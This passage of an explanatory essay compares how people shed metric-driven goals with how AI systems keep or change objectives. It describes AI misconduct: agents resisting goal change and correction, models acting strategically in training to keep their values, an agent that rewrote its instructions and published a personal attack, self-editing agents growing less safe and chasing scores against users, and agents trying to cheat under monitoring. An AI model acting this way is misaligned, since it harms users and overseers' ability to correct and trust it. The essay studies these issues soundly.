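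People can also have a good reason to quit and still fail to do it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this with a randomised experiment on smartphone use. When they let people set limits on their future screen time, use fell substantially, which suggests that many had wanted to cut down but hadn't managed to. Temporarily paying people to use social media less also reduced their use after the payments ended, a sign that the use was partly habit. In their model, self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

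These results are about time spent on apps, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from likes and follower counts. They do show that the puzzle leaves out a common obstacle. In the puzzle, a captured person lacks a reason to quit, but many people who overuse social media apparently have one already. A tool helped them by letting them decide before they were tempted.

### How far people quit on their own initiative

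People routinely quit metrics on their own initiative, if that only means that they make the change themselves. Most of the former trackers did, and nobody had to retrain them. Apart from those whose circumstances changed, most stopped because tracking was a hassle or exposed too much about them, because they doubted the data or disliked what it revealed, or because they had learned enough.

Quitting a metric because you see that it has become a bad aim is a much greater achievement. Nguyen and his student both did this, and the man with the location app probably did too. Epstein and colleagues built their categories from what people told them, so this reason for quitting would probably have had its own category if it were common. But many of their respondents may never have been captured. Neither Epstein and colleagues nor Attig and Franke followed a group of captured people to see how many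 escaped, so the success rate is unknown.

Even the clearest cases involved other people and some luck. The student needed a lecture, and Nguyen needed Sherwood's remark and a side project he had kept up in secret. He also needed to stop improving at climbing. If he had been more talented, he might have kept chasing grades for years.

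## Whether an AI system can change its own objective

Nguyen's student lived differently after hearing one lecture, whereas a flattering chatbot could have an equally good conversation about its flattery and still flatter the next user just as much.

Developers usually keep a model's weights fixed while people use it, so a conversation doesn't change them. Suppose a user spends an hour showing a chatbot that it endorses false claims. The chatbot may agree, explain how training on ratings produced the habit, and answer more candidly for the rest of the hour, since each reply depends on the whole conversation. A new conversation starts without that text, and the habit returns because the weights are the same. The developers might later train the model on the user's criticism, but the change would then be made by the developers rather than the model.

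It is also hard to tell whether the chatbot had any insight in the first place, because a model that has learned to agree with its users will tend to agree with a user who says it agrees too much.

### Why a system might keep a bad goal

Developers could let a model go on learning instead of fixing its weights. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), that a capable system might keep its goal even then. A system that picks actions by how well they serve its goal will judge a change of goal in the same way, and a future self with a different goal will usually do less to achieve the current goal. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books and would work against everything it had valued if someone gave it the goal of burning them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency *goal-content integrity*. He limits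 it to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, because any sensible agent drops a subgoal when it finds a better way to reach its final goal.

An imaginary agent plans a man's days and values only the number of steps he takes. It can keep this goal or rewrite itself to value his health. It expects him to walk 10,000 steps a day if it keeps the goal, but only 6,000 if it changes, because it would then let him rest his sore knees. It judges both futures by its current goal, so it doesn't change. It may correctly predict that he would be healthier after the change and that its later self would approve, but neither fact affects its choice because it values only steps.

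People sometimes reason like this too. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of future brain-like AI, says in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted.

Omohundro and Bostrom both allow exceptions to their claim that an agent will tend to protect its goals from change. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or delete part of its goal because storing it takes too many resources. Bostrom adds that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as being motivated by compassion. This is the closest case to a person reconsidering their values, but the agent would already need to have such a goal.

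### Three ways to value the future

Whether an agent protects its goal depends on how it evaluates the future, as Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent acts to make the total as high as it can. They imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that returns the maximum score of 1 whatever happens. They then compare three kinds of agent:

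- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it changes.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but predicts that a changed self will choose differently.

Some invented figures show how they differ. Suppose each turn's score counts for 10% less than the one before, so a steady score of s per turn adds up to s ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10s. The agent will average 0.5 a turn by the original function if it keeps playing properly, and 0.1 if it rewrites its goal and stops trying to win.

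| Agent | Value of staying the same | Value of rewriting its goal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent counts every turn after the rewrite as a perfect score. The ignorant agent wrongly expects its play to stay the same, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent avoids both errors. Bill Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a certain kind of ideal agent won't modify itself, assuming it would do so only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues dropped that assumption and proved that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will make only changes that are harmless as judged by its original goal.

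This is reassuring only if the original goal was right. Everitt and colleagues note that if the designers specified the goal badly and try to fix it, the realistic agent will resist. A realistic agent whose utility function counted steps would therefore resist attempts to replace the step count. A hedonistic agent would give up the count easily, but only for a goal that any outcome would satisfy. Nguyen stopped chasing climbing grades because they were a bad goal, but neither agent would replace its goal for that reason.

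### How well the argument fits language models

These proofs concern ideal agents with a single explicit utility function. Nobody writes such a function into a language model, and models behave as if they had several competing tendencies. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a series of tasks and a constraint to follow throughout. The agents were more likely to abandon the constraint if it conflicted with values the model already favoured. Pressure from the environment and the build-up of earlier text also seemed to affect whether they abandoned it.

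*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested how agents respond when their assigned goal changes. An agent spent 15 steps of a simulation maximising profit, and then the researchers rewrote its instructions to make it minimise emissions for 10 more. Some families of models kept to the assigned goal much better than others, which doesn't look like the effect of a single fixed goal that is resistant to change. But these goals came from written instructions, so the experiments don't measure how firmly a model holds a tendency that training has put into its weights.

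Having more than one value also doesn't, by itself, make an agent willing to change its goal. Suppose the step-planning agent now scores each day as thousands of steps plus the man's health out of ten. A day with 10,000 steps and a health score of 3 is worth 13, and a day with 6,000 steps and a health score of 8 is worth 14, so the agent lets him rest. Its goal hasn't changed, and it would still resist replacing that goal with health alone. Under the new goal, he might walk 4,000 steps and reach a health score of 9, which is worth only 13 by the agent's current scoring. Several values help only if they conflict and the agent has no fixed rate for trading one off against another, or if one of them concerns what the agent should value.

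Byrnes thinks goal preservation is a very strong default for advanced AI, but not inevitable. Someone in a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made them content with the world as it is. But people often welcome changes in their desires over the decades and call this wisdom, though Byrnes admits it may be rationalisation. If a person's other desires can lead them to accept such changes, an AI system's other desires could do the same. This shows that exceptions to goal preservation are possible, but gives little indication of how common they would be.

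Current models can also criticise their own training when asked. A chatbot can explain that thumbs-up ratings reward flattery, so in one way it is better placed than John, who may never see what is wrong with his step count. It is more like the academic who sincerely decides that citations don't matter but still checks them every morning. Unlike her, though, a chatbot with fixed weights can't work on the habit.

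### Agents that rewrite their instructions and memory

Many developers now run language models as *agents*, which carry out long tasks with software tools and can keep files between sessions. In OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents, a file called SOUL.md describes the agent's character and another, MEMORY.md, stores what it has learned (*Autoreflection*, 2026). The model reads these files when it starts work. If it can also edit them, a conclusion it records today can affect what it does next month, even though its weights never change.

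When an agent can edit its own instructions, it can be hard to tell which ones it wrote, as a case from early 2026 shows. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python library, rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a long personal attack on him. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh reproduces the agent's soul file, the instructions that define its character. The file included "This file is yours to evolve" and "Don't stand down". The anonymous operator said they didn't know when the second line had appeared. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction at 75%, but he can't tell how much of its combative character it had written for itself. The agent later posted an apology, but the attack stayed online. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), a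 study run after this incident, did not allow its agents to edit their soul files.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports controlled experiments on agents that learn from records of their earlier work. One coding agent summarised useful strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming problems, and nobody retrained its model or tried to corrupt it. Afterwards, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and carried out 20.6%, up from 0.6%.

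The same researchers found something very close to metric-driven value change. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback those actions had earned, then gave the agent a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had scored well, against the interests of the user or the business. A medical agent whose history showed high scores for reassurance suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. These results show that an agent can come to pursue a score through its stored history alone. How often an agent would build up such a history in normal use is still unknown, because the researchers composed these ones themselves.

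*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and compared each self-editing agent with a twin that couldn't edit itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for an imaginary user. During a first set of tasks, the self-editing agent could rewrite its instructions, its way of handling memory, or its tools. The researchers then froze it and gave both agents a second set of tasks, each of which they could complete safely. The self-editing agents completed 47.2% of these tasks and their twins 35.7%. The self-editing agents failed on safety in 43.9% of tests, while the twins never did.

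That last contrast exaggerates the effect, because the researchers had searched for runs in which only the self-editing agent failed. Across all the test versions, the self-editing agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (about 32%) and their twins failed 833 times (about 24%). Editing didn't always make an agent worse, since only the twin failed in 242 of these versions. A typical bad edit turned a local shortcut into a general rule. For example, one agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the user asked it to.

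These agents got better at their tasks while their conduct, on the whole, got worse. This may be because the agent learned after each early task whether it had completed the job, but the researchers never showed it the safety scores. It had no evidence that its conduct was getting worse, just as John has no evidence about the operas he skips.

The problem remains when an agent can change its weights. Shao and colleagues also examined models that invent practice problems and train on them. Every model they tested became less safe, and the decline was gradual in the two they followed through 200 training steps. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) reports a similar decline in agents that learned from repeated rewards for breaking their constraints.

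The most ambitious systems rewrite their own program code. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that proposes changes to itself, tests the new versions, and keeps an archive of working ones to build on. After 80 rounds, its success rate on a standard set of software repairs had risen from 20% to 50%. However, the researchers chose the test and so set the direction of the changes. The agent did not evaluate whether repairing software was the right aim. The researchers warn that if a test omits something important, such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify the fault. They also suggest including safety in the test, so that the same process might improve safety.

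### AI systems that correct other AI systems

Models can already do much of the work of correcting other models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that were set to fix ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy and reward hacking. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, and submitted it to a separate evaluator. It could keep trying for up to two days.

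Their score resembles the recovery measure R, but it uses a perfect result as the target instead of the model's past:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The researchers combined several tests of each fault, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's result on every test. Agents that worked with only one test found methods that didn't carry over to others. With several tests, the best method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen.

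The agents' best methods beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their ideas after seeing results, while the researchers had up to eight hours and only one attempt. In another trial, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early checkpoint of the stronger Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the checkpoint's gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

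AI agents corrected another AI model here, but the model didn't correct itself. People decided that flattery was a fault, chose the tests for it and started the process. The small model didn't detect the fault or request a correction. The agents reduced the work needed to correct a model from outside, which could matter a great deal to developers with many faults to fix.

Nothing in the method rules out a model doing the same for a copy of itself, but the model's own faults would affect the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that AI researchers with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Opus 4.8 also monitored the Opus 4.8 agents for cheating. It found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, but could have missed others because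 of faults it shared with the agents.

### Training a system to accept correction

If a system seldom corrects itself, developers can try to make it accept correction from them. Researchers call this property *corrigibility*. A corrigible system lets its developers retrain it or shut it down and doesn't deceive them to avoid either.

The step-planning agent shows why it is hard to get a system to accept correction by rewarding it. The agent expects 10,000 steps a day if it keeps its goal and 6,000 if its designers correct it. Suppose they offer a bonus, counted in steps, for accepting the correction. If the bonus is below 4,000, the agent still does better by resisting. If it is above 4,000, the agent does better when they correct it, whether or not anything is wrong, so it has a reason to misbehave and earn the bonus. At exactly 4,000, the agent is indifferent and would do nothing to stop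 the designers' off switch from breaking.

Developers of language models train them on examples and ratings that favour cooperation with human oversight, rather than setting a bonus in this way. This can work well in the situations that the training covers, but it relies on the same kind of process that produced the flattery. Developers can only reward behaviour that looks cooperative to the raters, so a model might learn to accept correction only where refusing would be penalised. In some experiments, models have behaved strategically during training to keep the values they already had.

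A system can also be too easy to correct. A fully corrigible chatbot would accept retraining on thumbs-up ratings as readily as retraining against flattery. Byrnes points out more generally that an AI system that blocks changes to its desires is useful to its programmers if those desires are good and harmful if they are bad. He sees the same dilemma in deciding when to stop training, and he offers no general solution. A system that keeps learning from a flawed reward will fit the reward's flaws more and more closely, while one that stops early will keep its existing mistakes.

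### What people have that these systems lack

People also judge new values by their old ones, so the goal-preservation argument implies that they should resist changing their values too. Bostrom says they don't always do so partly because they often don't know exactly what their final goals are, and because those goals can be inconsistent. He also mentions parenthood, which people may choose while expecting it to change what they value.

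Byrnes's account of the brain suggests a further reason. He distinguishes two kinds of learning that continue throughout life. One updates beliefs, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other updates desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The argument about the step-planning agent assumes that the agent will change its goal only if it judges that the change serves its present goal, but a person's desires can change without their decision or approval. The change can be for the worse, which is why Byrnes avoids cigarettes.

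It also matters that the metric doesn't control these signals, even if it controls John's plans. His knees hurt whether or not he has reached his target, and boredom or misery of the kind Millgram describes can build up while the score is rising.

Current AI systems have some of what they would need to change their own objectives. Their tendencies do compete, as the coding agents' broken constraints suggest. Most deployed models don't keep updating their weights, though agents that can edit files have a partial substitute. They mainly lack a signal independent of the metric. When developers train a chatbot on user ratings, those ratings are its only feedback, so more of the same training would make it more flattering.

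Designers could supply a second signal. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that links refunds with good feedback and starts offering refunds to people who never asked for one. A monthly report of what those refunds cost the business might do for that agent what sore knees do for John. But somebody would first have to notice that customer feedback leaves out the cost, whereas John's knees get sore without anyone having to design that signal.

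## What comes back when a metric is taken away

People sometimes lose a metric without choosing to, as when a website drops a feature, a school abolishes its ranking or an employer ends a bonus scheme. These cases are good evidence of how much of people's earlier values comes back. People who give up a metric by choice have usually begun to see it as a bad aim already, so their recovery may come more from that change of mind than from losing the metric. When someone else removes it, everyone loses it at once, including those who would happily have kept it.

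### GitHub's streak counters

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Until 19 May 2016, each user's profile showed how many days in a row the user had contributed, along with their longest such streak. GitHub then removed both counters without warning. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) used the site's public records to reconstruct the daily streaks of 433,138 developers. They included only developers whose location they could infer, because a streak depends on when midnight falls where the developer lives.

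Many developers gave up their streaks over the following weeks. The share of developers on a streak of more than 20 days had often dropped before, around holidays or when GitHub's servers failed, but it usually recovered about 20 days later, once people had built new streaks. After GitHub removed the counters, the share fell more gradually and kept falling. The table compares streaks that began in early 2016 with those that began in early 2017, except in the last three rows, which compare the year before the change with the year after.

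| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of streaks longer than 14 days | nearly 26 days | 22 days |
| Streaks of at least 14 days that passed 100 days | 4.4% | 2.0% |
| Days with a single contribution, in streaks of at least 60 days | 36% | 32% |
| Weekend share of contributions, all developers | 21.88% | 21.79% |
| Weekend share, developers with a streak of at least 20 days | 24.33% | 23.99% |

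Before the streak counter was removed, developers near the end of a long streak made just one contribution, the minimum needed to continue a streak, on over 40% of days. Afterwards, they did so on about 36% of days. Some of them had evidently been contributing to keep the count going.

The weekend shares barely moved. When Moldon and colleagues looked only at active developers in the weeks around the removal, they estimated larger drops, of roughly 2 to 10 percentage points depending on how many weeks they included. The counters probably pushed some people to work at weekends, but we can't tell how many from a range that wide.

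Not everyone reacted to the counter's removal. The share of developers on streaks of more than 200 days didn't drop straight away. Developers in China largely kept up their 20-day streaks, which the researchers suggest may reflect longer working hours; losing a counter makes little difference to people who code every day for work.

The researchers also followed more than 1,600 developers who had signed up for challenges to code 100 days in a row. Many abandoned their streaks as soon as the counters disappeared. Others carried on to 100 days without a counter, many of whom stopped before day 105. Without the counters, developers still had the target and could keep count in a journal that came with the challenge, just as John could count his steps without a Fitbit.

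Removing the counters for everybody also hid other people's streaks, which no single developer could have done by quitting. Before the change, 25.3% of developers who had managed a 32-day streak had a mutual follower who had managed one too. A year later, 11.2% did. Part of that fall is due to long streaks becoming rarer, but the tendency of these developers to cluster together more than chance would produce also fell by about half. Clustering hardly changed for eight-day streaks, so seeing friends' streaks seems to have mattered mainly to people on long streaks.

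None of this shows what the developers valued. Suppose Priya kept up a streak to impress recruiters, while Tom had come to feel that a day without a contribution was wasted. Priya was responding to an incentive, like the law school administrators who tried to raise their rank, and would stop once recruiters couldn't see the number. Tom might stop too, or might carry on for years. The fall in streaks could be mostly due to people like Priya, whose values had never changed. Some of the people who went on past 200 days may love programming and others may be fully captured by the metric, but their records would look the same.

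The removal was also partial. GitHub kept a calendar on each profile that shades each day by how much the developer contributed, so anyone who wanted to look consistent still could. The researchers also did not observe what happened when the counters first appeared, so they had no earlier level to measure recovery against.

### Whether rewards do lasting damage to motivation

Psychologists have long worried that a reward can reduce a person's existing interest in an activity. If so, taking the reward away would leave them less interested than if they had never received it. One version of this idea is the *overjustification effect*, in which a person who is paid for something they enjoy may conclude that they do it for the pay, and lose interest when the pay stops.

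In 1973, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied nursery-school children who liked to draw. They promised some of them a certificate for drawing. A week or two later, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had received nothing. Children who got the certificate as a surprise didn't lose interest.

In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan reviewed 101 experiments in which people could choose whether to continue an activity after the rewards had ended. Oleg Urminsky, a marketing professor, summarises the results in an essay for Chicago Booth. People who had earned money or another tangible reward for the activity did less of it afterwards than people who had never been rewarded, while college students who had been praised did more. Deci and colleagues explained the drop by arguing that people enjoy autonomy, the feeling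 that they are acting by choice, and that a reward with conditions attached takes this feeling away.

It isn't obvious which of these results applies to a score, because a step count can work like praise for doing well or like a prize you have to earn. *Wellbeing in the Making* (Karapanos, Gouveia and colleagues, 2016) mentions an earlier study in which people who counted their steps with a pedometer walked more but enjoyed walking less. If John's Fitbit made walking less enjoyable for him, taking it away might end his obsession without bringing back the pleasure.

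Indranil Goswami noticed that laboratory studies of adults had generally measured behaviour only immediately after the reward ended. For his dissertation, *The Dynamic Effect of Incentives on Post-Reward Task Engagement* (2016), he designed experiments that continued to measure behaviour after that point. Goswami and Urminsky published the work under the same title in 2017.

Each participant chose 30 times between a maths puzzle and an entertaining video advertisement, both lasting 30 seconds. The puzzle was to find the two numbers in a grid of 12 that added up to 10. The first eight choices were unpaid. For the next ten, some participants earned 5 cents for every puzzle they solved, and they knew in advance that the offer covered only that round. The last 12 choices were unpaid.

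In the first experiment, with 77 people, the paid group chose the puzzle 88% of the time while they could earn money from it, compared with 61% for the group that was never paid. On the first choice after the payments ended, the paid group showed the drop that the older studies had found, with 53% choosing the puzzle against 72% of the unpaid group. But over the whole of the last round the two groups were almost level, at 66% and 65%.

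Goswami then pooled ten studies with 1,098 participants and found the same brief dip. It had effectively disappeared by the third unpaid choice, about a minute and a half after the money stopped. Later in the round, the people who had earned money did slightly more puzzles than they had at the start. Most of them did not dip even on the first unpaid choice, when 41% fell below their own earlier average, compared with 26% of the unpaid group.

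His explanation is that people like to balance effort and leisure. Having worked harder than usual for the money, they wanted a break. Three further experiments support this:

- He gave some participants an easy 90-second activity as soon as the payments ended, and 66% of them chose the puzzle straight afterwards, about the same as people who had never earned anything. When the activity required them to make choices, only 48% did. If the payments had harmed people's sense of autonomy, having choices should have helped.
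- He varied the payment. On the first unpaid choice, 45% of those who had earned 1 or 5 cents a puzzle chose it, against 56% of the unpaid group and 63% of those who had earned 50 cents. If rewards do damage by controlling people, the largest reward should have done the most.
- He paid some people to watch the videos instead. They showed no drop afterwards, presumably because they had nothing to rest from.

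This is good evidence that a reward doesn't automatically ruin an activity people enjoy, but much weaker evidence about metrics that people have followed for years. The paid round lasted about five minutes, with ten 30-second tasks, and nobody had changed how they lived because of the puzzles. A wish for a short break also can't explain why the nursery-school children were still drawing less a week or two later.

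Evidence from longer schemes partly fills the gap. Goswami reviewed 18 field studies of temporary incentives for behaviors such as going to the gym, giving up smoking and working productively. None found that people ended up worse than if they had never had the incentive. Urminsky also describes a trial by the economist Roland Fryer in Dallas, where schools paid seven- and eight-year-olds $2 for each book they read and passed a quiz on. Their reading comprehension improved, but after the payments ended, the gains shrank by half and were no longer statistically significant. The children still did no worse than those who had never been paid.

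However, overjustification theory predicts that rewards reduce motivation when people already enjoy the activity, and few people enjoy giving up smoking. Many of these field studies therefore hardly test the theory, though they do count against the broader warning that temporary rewards generally backfire.

Over the whole unpaid round, people who had earned the 50-cent payments chose the puzzle 74% of the time, compared with 53% for those who had never earned anything. Taking the money away didn't return them to where they had been. Goswami suggests that a well-rewarded activity becomes more attractive in itself. That is harmless with maths puzzles, but if metrics work the same way, the people who did best on one may be slowest to lose their taste for whatever it rewarded.

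### Cases where the old behaviour did not return

The best-known case of a change that outlasted its cause comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents sometimes collected their children late, and a teacher had to wait with them. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six of the centres, chosen at random, fine parents 10 shekels (less than $3) per child for being at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later, the centres dropped the fine.

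Late collections at the six centres with a fine rose from an average of 8 a week before it was introduced to 19.5 a week during its last four weeks. In the four weeks after the centres dropped the fine, the average was 18.7, a recovery of about 0.07 on the scale where 1 means a full return. The four centres that never had a fine showed no significant trend.

A fine, like a metric, puts a number on something that used to be vague, in this case what a parent owes a teacher who stays late, although nobody pursues a fine as a target. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for why removing it didn't help. The fine may have given parents information about the penalty for lateness. The contract hadn't specified what would happen to parents who were often late, and they might have feared that the centre would expel their child. Parents could infer from the small fine that nothing worse was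 coming, and they still knew that after it was removed. Or the fine may have replaced a social norm against abusing the teacher's kindness in staying late. Once the extra time had a price, parents saw it as a service, and they continued to see it that way after the fine was removed.

The researchers couldn't tell which explanation was right. They also watched for only four weeks after the fine ended, so they might have missed a slow recovery, though not a fast one. Parents had needed only a few weeks to become much later than before. The effect may not be common. In later online surveys about an imaginary day care, people said that a fine would make them more punctual, and their answers returned to the starting level once it was removed. These answers aren't strong evidence against what real parents did, but they are a reason not to expect every fine to work like the ones in Haifa.

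People who use activity trackers may stop doing an activity when nothing is measuring it. Attig and Franke's *I track, therefore I walk* (2019) surveyed 210 users, asking them to imagine being without their tracker, and found that a loss of motivation to be active was part of everyday use. This loss was stronger among people who exercised for external reasons, such as rewards, and among those who dislike uncertainty.

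Cafritz (2024), in *Inadvertent User Outcomes of Wearable Health Technology*, gave the same scenarios to 212 American college students. In one, they have left their tracker at home and need to get to the fourth floor. In another, it is broken and the repair will take five days. Only 9% of the students scored above the midpoint of the scale, which both studies used as the threshold for dependence. Dependence therefore seems to affect a minority, at least at one small college, though people may not predict their own behaviour well. Being without a tracker for five days is also different from giving it up. Someone who expects it back soon may skip the stairs until then because those steps won't count, but might start taking them again if it were gone for good.

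Removing the tracker could leave people who are dependent on it less active than they were before they had one. For example, a man who walked 6,000 steps a day before he got a tracker and 10,000 with it might drop to 4,000 without it. Neither survey measured how active people were before they began tracking, so neither shows how often this happens.

### A paid month without Facebook

Some people return to a metric, or a whole system of metrics, as soon as they can. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested whether the effects of temporarily removing Facebook would last. They paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time on other things, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They knew less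 about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater wellbeing.

People who were paid to stay off Facebook for four weeks used it a good deal less afterwards than they had before, although they were free to use it as much as they liked. They also put a lower value on it. This case combines removal by others with quitting by choice, because the payment got people off Facebook without their first having to decide that it was bad for them, and nobody was paying them to stay away once the four weeks were over.

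The month away may have worked by giving people evidence they had lacked. If someone paid John to leave the Fitbit in a drawer for a month, he might go to the opera again and be able to compare it with his evening walks. But the month away may also have simply broken a habit. And since it removed friends, news and arguments along with the likes and follower counts, we can't tell how much of the effect came from losing the numbers.

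### Why some changes last

These studies differ in too many ways to compare neatly, and none was designed to test what makes a change permanent. Length of exposure is an obvious candidate. After about five minutes of payment, people were back to normal in 90 seconds, whereas the effect of twelve weeks of fines lasted at least another month. At GitHub, the developers on the longest streaks were the slowest to react, although they were also the most likely to have coded every day anyway. But many of the Facebook users had presumably been on the site for years, and a month away still changed them, so long exposure doesn't always make a change permanent.

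It probably matters more whether the metric has changed what people expect of each other. Goswami's participants made their choices alone, and nobody's view of maths puzzles depended on anyone else's. At the day-care centres, a parent who went back to arriving on time would have saved the teacher almost no waiting, because other parents were still late. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that this alone could keep lateness high. Every parent might prefer the old arrangement and still have little reason to go back to it first.

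To recover, people also need an activity or routine to go back to. The people in Goswami's first experiment had liked the puzzles enough to choose them about two-thirds of the time without pay, and they could still do them when the money stopped. The GitHub developers still had software to write. By contrast, the man in Epstein and colleagues' survey who regretted giving up his exercise tracking had no routine that could continue without it.

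People who quit a metric by choice can go back to it, because it is still available. In their survey of former tracker users, Attig and Franke found that decisions to quit were more fragile among people who had used a tracker for their own reasons and trusted its measurements, probably because they had never turned against it. If Fitbit deleted step counting from every wristband overnight, John couldn't relapse so easily, and Shelley would have no count of her own to tempt him with. He would have his evenings free again, but he would still need his friends to invite him to the opera.

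## How much retraining undoes in an AI system

When GitHub removed its streak counters, many programmers changed their habits without being corrected. To correct a flattering chatbot, its developers have to replace or alter its weights. They can do this in four ways, which differ widely in cost and in how much of the earlier model they restore.

### Four ways to correct a model

The most exact way to undo the change is to restore a checkpoint saved before the damage. Storing one costs little because a model with 8 billion weights takes up only about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But restoring it discards any useful skills the model learned later, and the developers need a copy from the right moment. If the flattery developed gradually over weeks of training, they may struggle to tell which copy is free of it.

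Developers can reverse retraining if they planned ahead and confined the changes to an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained while the model's own weights stay fixed. In the most common kind, called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model calculates with W + BA, where W is a large grid of the original weights and B and A are much smaller grids. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, together they hold about 262,000. Deleting B and A leaves W exactly as it was before the retraining.

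Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, tested whether training could be undone in two small versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 3 billion weights. Where the training had changed only an adapter, a separate set of weights added to the model, removing the adapter restored the model's original output probabilities to within numerical precision. Models whose own weights Konduru had altered showed no recovery. Both results follow almost by definition, since the first group still had its original weights and the second had no saved copy to return to. They do show that developers can decide before training how easy it will be to undo, but deleting an adapter also deletes any useful skills it holds.

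A third option is to fine-tune the damaged model further, on examples of good answers or with a better reward. This needs no saved copy and can keep much of what the model has learned since. But it pushes the model towards good behaviour without restoring any earlier state, so the developers have to test how much of that behaviour has come back.

Finally, developers can retrain the model from scratch without the data or rewards that did the damage. This is by far the most expensive option. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, note that for today's language models, revisiting even a small fraction of the original data is prohibitive. Retraining from scratch avoids the damage if the developers know what to leave out, but it doesn't reproduce the model they had before, because the final weights also depend on random choices made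 during training.

### Whether good behaviour returns

Many experiments on further fine-tuning start from a problem called *emergent misalignment*. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers can produce this change reliably and then try to reverse it.

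In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and retrained it on secure code. After 35 training steps, using about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions counted as misaligned, and that was a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the insecure code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

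The recovery was less complete on a wider set of tests. Every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good examples mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, while examples from the same domain do more to reverse the original training. They also warn that their result may not hold for other types of misalignment.

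Other models can supply the correction too. In *distillation*, developers train a "student" model to match the output of a "teacher" model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, worked with models of 7 to 14 billion weights. They first made each student misaligned with bad answers of one narrow kind, such as medical tutoring or summaries of sports texts. Then they trained it with a well-behaved teacher in three ways:

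- The student imitated answers that the teacher had written.
- The student learned to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next word in those answers.
- The student wrote its own answers, and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given to each word the student chose.

All three brought misalignment close to the level of the original models. Plain fine-tuning on good answers worked about as well. Good answers from almost any of the 12 combinations of subject and task reduced misalignment to near zero, whichever task had caused it.

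Misaligned teachers were less effective than aligned ones. In one set of tests on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers 83.3% of the time on average. Their students started at 6.7% and reached 71.5% at most. Askin and colleagues suggest that good behaviour may come back more easily because these models went through extensive safety training before anyone misaligned them. If so, the experiments partly measure how easily a model returns to something it learned thoroughly. A chatbot trained on user ratings from the start might have much less to return to, like the law students who had never decided what they wanted from a school.

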